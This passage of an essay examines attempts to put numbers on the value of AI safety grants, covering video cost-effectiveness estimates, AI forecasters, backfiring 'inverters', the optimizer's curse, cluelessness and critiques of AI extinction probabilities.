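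These figures changed a lot as the model grew. The estimate for the stipends went from 560 research years per million dollars to 2,600, then to 18,000 and finally down to 340. The ranking of the student programmes was steadier, because the discount for delay affects them all in similar ways. But most of the inputs were quick guesses, and the Atlas organisers were too busy to check theirs. According to the post, a programme's result could differ by three orders of magnitude between two plausible views about which research is relevant.

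Commenters asked which inputs came from evidence and which from the Center's opinions, and they questioned the comparison rows. The scientist is worth 84 research years because the model assumes ten times the average ability and a topic ten times as relevant, which makes 100 before discounting. One commenter looked for the tenfold ability in the published code but found every ability setting equal to one.

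The quality-adjusted research year also departs from Sempere's scheme, which keeps disagreements about worth out of the narrow units. It includes the Center's opinion of each topic, so someone who disagrees has to rerun the model. The Center thanked QURI for creating Squiggle, and Sempere for early help, but did not cite the five steps.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about effective altruism, used a simpler unit in his 2024 *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*. He asked readers with experience in AI alignment to value various goods relative to one extra technical alignment researcher, and kept 50 of the 61 responses. The median respondent valued a researcher as much as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker. The medians also implied that improving US AI policy by five percentage points was worth about as much as 13 technical academics. One commenter found this absurdly low,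 given the US government's power. Another replied that "5%" was so badly defined that any clarification would change the answer wildly. Alexander did not cite Sempere either.

### Minutes of attention

In 2025, Manifund's Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch attempted a "GiveWell for AI safety", starting with videos because their audiences are easy to measure. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) multiplied the minutes people spent watching a channel by three judgements: how influential the audience was, how well the videos conveyed their message, and how far the evaluator agreed with that message, which could be negative. Readers could copy the spreadsheet and enter their own judgements, which comes closer to what Sempere wanted.

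Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar. By the same post's estimates, YouTube advertising buys about eight minutes per dollar, not adjusted for quality. Abramovitch and Chen named Alexander's survey as an example of useful units and did not mention Sempere.

The video makers soon disputed the data. Trazzi, who posts clips about AI safety on TikTok, said the estimate of how long people watched them was ten times too low and that his costs were $8,000, not $24,000. His figures raised the clips' score from 18 to 389 per dollar. Abramovitch defended the higher cost because it included unpaid work. Robert Miles, the best-known maker of AI safety videos, calculated that missing videos and an overestimate of his funding had made him look 12 to 15 times less cost-effective than he was. These are large errors for the measurable part of the calculation, but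 the creators could find and contest them because the numbers were public.

Other critics questioned the use of viewer minutes as the unit. Dickens suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's clips came first with 217, and the runner-up had 36. Another commenter compared measuring viewer minutes to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents.

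Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, gave the example of a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, that urged people to email their representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A much more polished video from another channel got 1.4 million views but, according to people Trazzi spoke to, led to far fewer emails. The original ranking did not include Siliconversations. Trazzi doubted that emails were the right measure for every video, since some are only a first step towards a career change years later. He suggested comparing videos that have the same purpose.

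Figures like these can still influence spending. Mox, a community space, has justified a paid fellowship for twenty new video makers by saying that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 minutes of viewing. An average for existing channels may be a poor predictor for beginners, many of whom will never find an audience.

### Cost and automation

Sempere estimated that the September trial took everyone involved 20 to 40 hours in total, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. He guessed that effective altruist funders made 300 to 1,000 grants a year, so evaluating them all this way would take 0.5 to 2 full-time staff. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving's main AI fund lists 189 grants for 2025, worth $324 million, or an average of $1.7 million each. At Sempere's rate, evaluating them would take about 500 to 900 hours. The time required is a weak reason not to evaluate grants of this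 size, which could justify much more than five hours each and the slower, explicit models that Sempere came to prefer.

Few people have taken this up in public. In the discussion Trazzi started, Chen said in April 2026 that Manifund had no further evaluations planned, though he hoped others would produce them.

Language models can now do the research behind a forecast as well as draft Squiggle code. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by an employee of the forecasting company FutureSearch, applied the company's AI forecaster to 18 AI safety proposals, each at three levels of funding. The system made an average of 78 searches per proposal. With no donation, it gave ControlAI, a campaign group, a 39% chance of getting 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US to back its statements. It estimated that a $1 million donation would raise that chance to 70%. For AI Safety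 Camp, a research training programme, it estimated that $50,000 would raise the chance of established groups adopting two of its outputs from 16% to 26%. The camp's gain in probability per dollar is more than six times as large, but the two outcomes differ in value, so a donor still needs to estimate how much one is worth relative to the other.

In 2022, Sempere thought that forecasting systems were too weak to estimate changes in existential risk reliably. They have improved a great deal since. Metaculus now runs tournaments that compare AI forecasters with professionals, but on questions whose answers are known within months. Nobody can score or train a forecaster directly on changes in existential risk, because the true change is never observed.

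Sempere's way around this was to have forecasters predict what a careful evaluation would conclude. Machines could now make these predictions for every grant at little expense, but a prediction can only be as good as the evaluation it is meant to match. In the September trial, a person's answer often depended on which of two methods they used.

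## What are the main objections to putting numbers on speculative AI safety work?

Gavin Leech, who had read a draft of the five steps, thought the first three alone could be worth millions of dollars. He was much less hopeful about the fourth and explained why in a comment under the post.

### Considerations that reverse a project's value

Leech thought Sempere had understated how disruptive crucial considerations can be. Most of Sempere's examples, such as the discount rate, change a project's value by degrees. Leech was more worried about "inverters", which turn a good project into a harmful one. Another inverter may then turn it good again, and he saw no particular reason why they should ever run out. An evaluator who misses only the last one will recommend the opposite of the right action.

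This could happen with work on AI control, meaning safeguards that should stop AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. The obvious effect is to make an AI takeover less likely, but the research might also speed up AI capabilities or make companies complacent. It might inspire other people to work on safety, which is good unless they would otherwise have done something more useful. DiGiovanni (2025) put invented numbers on this case in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. The model assigns values to four possible outcomes: 0 if AI systems disempower humanity and settle space, 0.6 if benevolent humans settle it, −0.1 if malevolent humans do, and 0.5 for everything else.

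Suppose that control research lowers the chance of AI takeover by half a percentage point and of "everything else" by one point. The chance of the benevolent outcome rises by one point and of the malevolent outcome by half a point. The net effect is

0.01 × 0.6 + 0.005 × (−0.1) − 0.01 × 0.5 = +0.0005.

Now suppose that the research backfires and raises the chance of takeover by half a point, with the extra point coming out of "everything else":

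0.01 × 0.6 + 0.005 × (−0.1) − 0.02 × 0.5 = −0.0045.

A shift of one percentage point has turned a small benefit into a harm nine times as large.

Sempere replied that people who don't quantify face inverters too, and that quantification only makes the problem more visible. He is right, because a grantmaker who funds control research on a hunch is also assuming that it won't backfire, and probably hasn't written that assumption down. In 2026, Sempere counted effective altruists' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic among the movement's actions that had backfired.

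His reply still leaves the evaluator without a method. Leech considered investing slightly less in everything as a hedge, and thought it sounded absurd. But an evaluator who expects to discover inverters should already value the project at less. If each of five undiscovered considerations has an independent one-in-five chance of reversing the sign, and none of them changes the size of the effect, the expected value falls to

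(1 − 2 × 0.2)⁵ = 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08,

or 8% of the original estimate. A project exposed to only one such consideration would keep 60%. This favours projects with fewer ways to backfire, so the discount can change a ranking. It can't help if Leech is right that the inverters never stop, because the expected value then shrinks towards zero. Intuition would be no better off in that case.

### Wide estimates that look alike

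Leech also predicted that, even if all five steps succeeded, a careful estimate of a longtermist project would span at least seven orders of magnitude, with part of the range below zero. He expected most of the distributions to look similar even if people had built them from very different premises. Users would find them uninformative and compare only the means, which would waste the work put into the rest of each distribution.

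The mean is a poor summary of an estimate this wide. If the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution spans seven orders of magnitude, the mean is about 160,000 times the median and higher than 99% of the distribution. Ranking such projects by their means therefore amounts to ranking them by their far tails, where evaluators have the least evidence.

Sempere accepted that the estimates would be wide, but thought they would at least rule out dead ends. His example was criminal justice reform in the United States. Open Philanthropy made hundreds of grants in this area over six years, totalling more than $130 million, then spun the programme off because it thought GiveWell's top charities could often do more good per dollar. Sempere was pretty sure that any decent evaluation system would have predicted this. He may be right, but he was judging with hindsight. Criminal justice reform also helps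 people who are alive now, and a funder can compare it with malaria nets without estimating the risk of extinction. The example is therefore weak evidence that numbers would separate good AI safety grants from bad ones.

A better defence is that two wide estimates can share most of their uncertainty, which makes them easier to compare. If their errors are independent and each interval spans seven orders of magnitude, a project whose median is ten times the other's has only a 63% chance of being better. The medians would have to differ nearly fortyfold for that chance to reach 70%, the bottom of the range that Sempere considered normal after proper study.

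But two AI safety projects share many unknowns, such as how likely a catastrophe is, and these cancel when one project's value is divided by the other's, much as in Gooen's argument for relative values. If each project's remaining uncertainty is an independent interval of about 1.6 orders of magnitude, a tenfold gap between their estimates means a 92% chance that the project with the higher estimate is better. A funder can't see this by comparing two separate charts, so one model has to calculate the ratio directly. The cancellation doesn't work between an AI safety grant and a malaria charity, because they share so few unknowns.

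### Intuition as a check on the model

In conversation, Leech also worried that people find it hard to overrule a bad model, even when their first intuition was better. Sempere answered that he would just demand grantmakers who could combine flawed models with their own intuitions, since otherwise the situation would be pretty hopeless.

Leech argued that intuition draws on everything a person knows, while a model contains only what somebody put into it, though he didn't think intuition was superior. He called this intuitive "smell test" all we have against model error, and regarded inverters as an especially nasty kind of model error. He also quoted a writer on AI who wouldn't put probabilities on the arrival of AGI because they feared the numbers would be stupider than the intuitions behind them.

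Sempere's GovAI estimate later that year supports both of them. Lifland distrusted the result because it left out the route to impact he considered most important, so the smell test worked as Leech described. But nobody caught the tenfold error in the arithmetic by intuition. Intuition seems most useful for noticing what is missing from a model. It is a poor check on the size of an unfamiliar quantity, because few people have any feel for whether a project is worth five basis points or fifty.

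### The optimizer's curse

An evaluator who compares many projects and picks the one with the highest estimate will usually pick one that looks better than it is. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it happens even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose that ten projects are equally good and that the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The project with the highest estimate will typically look about thirty times better than it is. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* asks whether an executive is right to feel sceptical when a seemingly fair analysis recommends a risky investment, then gives a parallel example in which an analysis recommends a project to reduce AI risk to Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's cofounder.

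In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky objected to ranking charities by rough calculations alone. One argument he criticized was that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because the stakes are so high that any imaginable chance of success is enough.

He compared a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, handled this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

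The same idea works for charities. The evaluator starts with a prior, which describes how good projects of this type usually are, and averages it with the new estimate. Each gets a weight of one divided by its variance, so a rough estimate counts for less. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky.

Suppose that an evaluator estimates that an AI safety project is 100 times as good as a typical one. On a log10 scale, the typical project is at 0 and the estimate is at 2. Let the prior have a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of projects are between a third and three times as good as the typical one. The estimate is rough, with an error of 1, or a factor of ten. The variances are 0.25 and 1, so the corrected value is

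(0 ÷ 0.25 + 2 ÷ 1) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.25 + 1 ÷ 1) = 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4.

The project is probably about 2.5 times (10^0.4) as good as a typical one, not 100 times. That figure is the median, while the mean falls from about 1,400 times to 4.3.

A better-studied project can now rank above it. If a second project is estimated at only 10 times the typical project, but with an error of 0.25, the corrected estimate is about 6.3 times (a base-10 logarithm of 0.8). Karnofsky complained that people who sensed their estimates were too high multiplied them by an arbitrary 10% or 20%, regardless of how rough each estimate was.

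The difficulty is choosing the prior. If its standard deviation is 1 instead of 0.5, the same estimate of 100 shrinks only to 10. David Barry showed how much this matters with a real case in a comment on Karnofsky's post. He started from a figure of $100 per life saved for treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that this was among the best 5% of results. A typical charity of this kind would then save a life for about $260 if the middle 95% spanned one order of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, or about $4,500 if they spanned four.

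Karnofsky concluded that evaluators can rarely write down a reasonable prior and should usually make the adjustment by intuition. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that this was an objection to raw estimates, not to the goal of maximising expected value. Ord also warned that bell-shaped priors are wrong for some problems. For example, a bell-shaped prior on a log scale rules out any chance that a project does harm, so the correction above leaves out inverters.

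In 2023, Sempere listed the optimizer's curse among the open problems of estimation. He knew that a Bayesian adjustment was possible and asked what it would look like in practice. This is still hard to answer for AI safety because nobody has measured how much the true value of projects varies. Trials in which people value the same grant twice help a little by putting a lower limit on the error, but they can't reveal mistakes that a person makes both times.

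A funder can rank projects without the exact correction if they all have the same prior and equally rough estimates, because the estimates then shrink by the same proportion on the log scale and stay in the same order. The correction matters most when a funder compares a speculative project with a well-studied one, or decides whether the top project is good enough to fund.

### Outcomes that nobody can list

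Karnofsky's correction assumes that an evaluator can at least attach probabilities to the outcomes. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, denies this for anyone who wants to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times. On this view, a person can prefer one action to another on those grounds only if they expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value. DiGiovanni argues that everyone's grasp of the consequences is too coarse to support that expectation, because some of the outcomes that matter have never occurred to anyone and people can describe the rest only vaguely. The paper concludes that nobody has an impartial reason, on balance, to prefer any action to any other.

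DiGiovanni uses imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" could mean that the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips or that it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe. One distribution might give the first outcome 80% and the second 20%, and another might reverse these. A project counts as better than an alternative only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. AI control fails this test because DiGiovanni considers the inputs behind both +0.0005 and −0.0045 reasonable. Averaging the two results would require weights, which would also be arbitrary.

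DiGiovanni objects to assuming that unknown considerations cancel out, because people don't discover considerations at random. For example, those who like to act may notice more reasons in favour of acting, and nobody knows which way all such biases lean overall.

Sempere replied during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026, an event for critics of the argument. He thought it was a mistake to refer to an idealised self at all. Suppose a person wins 100 for calling a coin toss correctly, loses 1,000 for calling it wrongly and gets nothing for abstaining. An ideal reasoner who could predict the toss would call it, but a real person should abstain, because a guess has an expected value of −450. DiGiovanni answered that the argument already allows for this, because a person who has no idea how the ideal reasoner would call the toss should expect a guess to lose money.

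Sempere mainly replied that people can compare options without calculating expected values. Suppose an action has some chance p of improving things by P and some chance q of making them worse by Q. If p is greater than q and P is greater than Q, then pP is greater than qQ and the action is worth taking, even if all four numbers are unknown. Similarly, he could know that a much stronger man would lift more than he would, even if he was very unsure how much either of them could lift. He later said that in such cases he doesn't use expected values at all and directly assesses which option is preferable.

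The logic is sound, and DiGiovanni accepts that some comparisons of this kind are possible. But for AI control, they disagree about whether p is greater than q. Sempere's example shows what a person would need to know, but it doesn't establish that anyone knows it.

The reply also doesn't fully support the 2022 proposal. A donor could know that a project does more good than harm without knowing whether it is better than another good project, or how much to pay for it. Sempere still thinks that people can sometimes estimate the risk of extinction given some action, and that they get better at assigning probabilities with practice.

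The competition behind the event drew 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the three judges saw promise in the winning entries but had not significantly changed their minds, and that they withheld a special prize of up to $50,000. This is only weak evidence that the argument is right, because DiGiovanni was one of the judges and had credited another judge, Jesse Clifton, with key points in the argument.

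One of the winners, Magnus Vinding, objected to the all-or-nothing test because a single distribution that gives a different ranking can turn a clear preference into no preference. He suggested measuring how strongly the evidence favours a project, for instance by dividing the gap between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For ranges of −1 to 9 and −2 to 4, this gives (4 − 1) ÷ (5 + 3), or about 0.38. Clifton liked the idea but doubted that anyone could say where the ranges end.

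Even if DiGiovanni is right, his argument is no reason to prefer intuition to Sempere's numbers, since it applies equally to intuitive judgements about the whole future. It could still matter to an AI safety donor, because DiGiovanni thinks that someone who responds by setting aside all the consequences they are clueless about should arguably support causes with near-term benefits instead.

### Are AI risk probabilities too unreliable?

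A narrower criticism concerns the probability of extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or a good track record. Insurers have past cases of car accidents, and scientists can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no accepted theory. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that there have been too few deaths from AI to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

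That leaves track records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that detecting the difference would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another. This is a serious problem for Sempere's third step, which calls for forecasts in basis points, far below 1%. No realistic track record could show that a forecaster is accurate at that scale.

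Existing forecasts also disagree. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%. A project that removed a hundredth of the risk would lower it by 3 basis points on the first figure and 0.38 on the second. This eightfold difference cancels out when a donor compares two AI safety projects that each remove some fraction of the same risk, but not when the donor compares an AI safety project with work on pandemics.

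A reader of their essay objected that measuring a policy's effect requires an estimate of what would happen without it. For AI, this is unclear because companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell them. This is less of an obstacle for Sempere, who needs to imagine the world without one particular project, not without any safety work.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They say a government needs to justify its probabilities to the people whose freedom it restricts, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A donor choosing between two charities is a private decision maker, so an estimate could be good enough for the donor to fund a campaign for a law and still be a poor argument when a campaigner uses it to support that law.

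In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), a product manager at Metaculus, disagreed even about policy, arguing that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful there too. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, takes a position in between. Lohn agrees that there is little empirical evidence and concedes that experts' guesses may be the best available. But analysts can ask experts for things other than probabilities, and Lohn recommends additional tools for handling the uncertainty.

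### Would a grantmaker use the numbers?

In answer to Sempere's closing question, a grantmaker who had worked with the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that help the movement grow, said that an evaluation might be very useful even if the grantmaker didn't trust its final number, because it would identify the most important uncertainties about a grant. But the grantmaker also thought the numbers might feel too brittle and speculative to use, and the qualitative insights might be fairly obvious.

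Another commenter was puzzled that some people whose judgement they highly respected used explicit estimates far less than they could. The commenter doubted that these people lacked the skill and suspected that the method had real drawbacks. This is reasonable, though experienced people may also avoid estimates because making them takes a long time or because nobody around them does it.

The grantmaker still thought the idea was very much worth trying. If Sempere or someone else with a good record in quantitative estimation wanted to evaluate some of the fund's past grants, the grantmaker would very likely support paying for the work.
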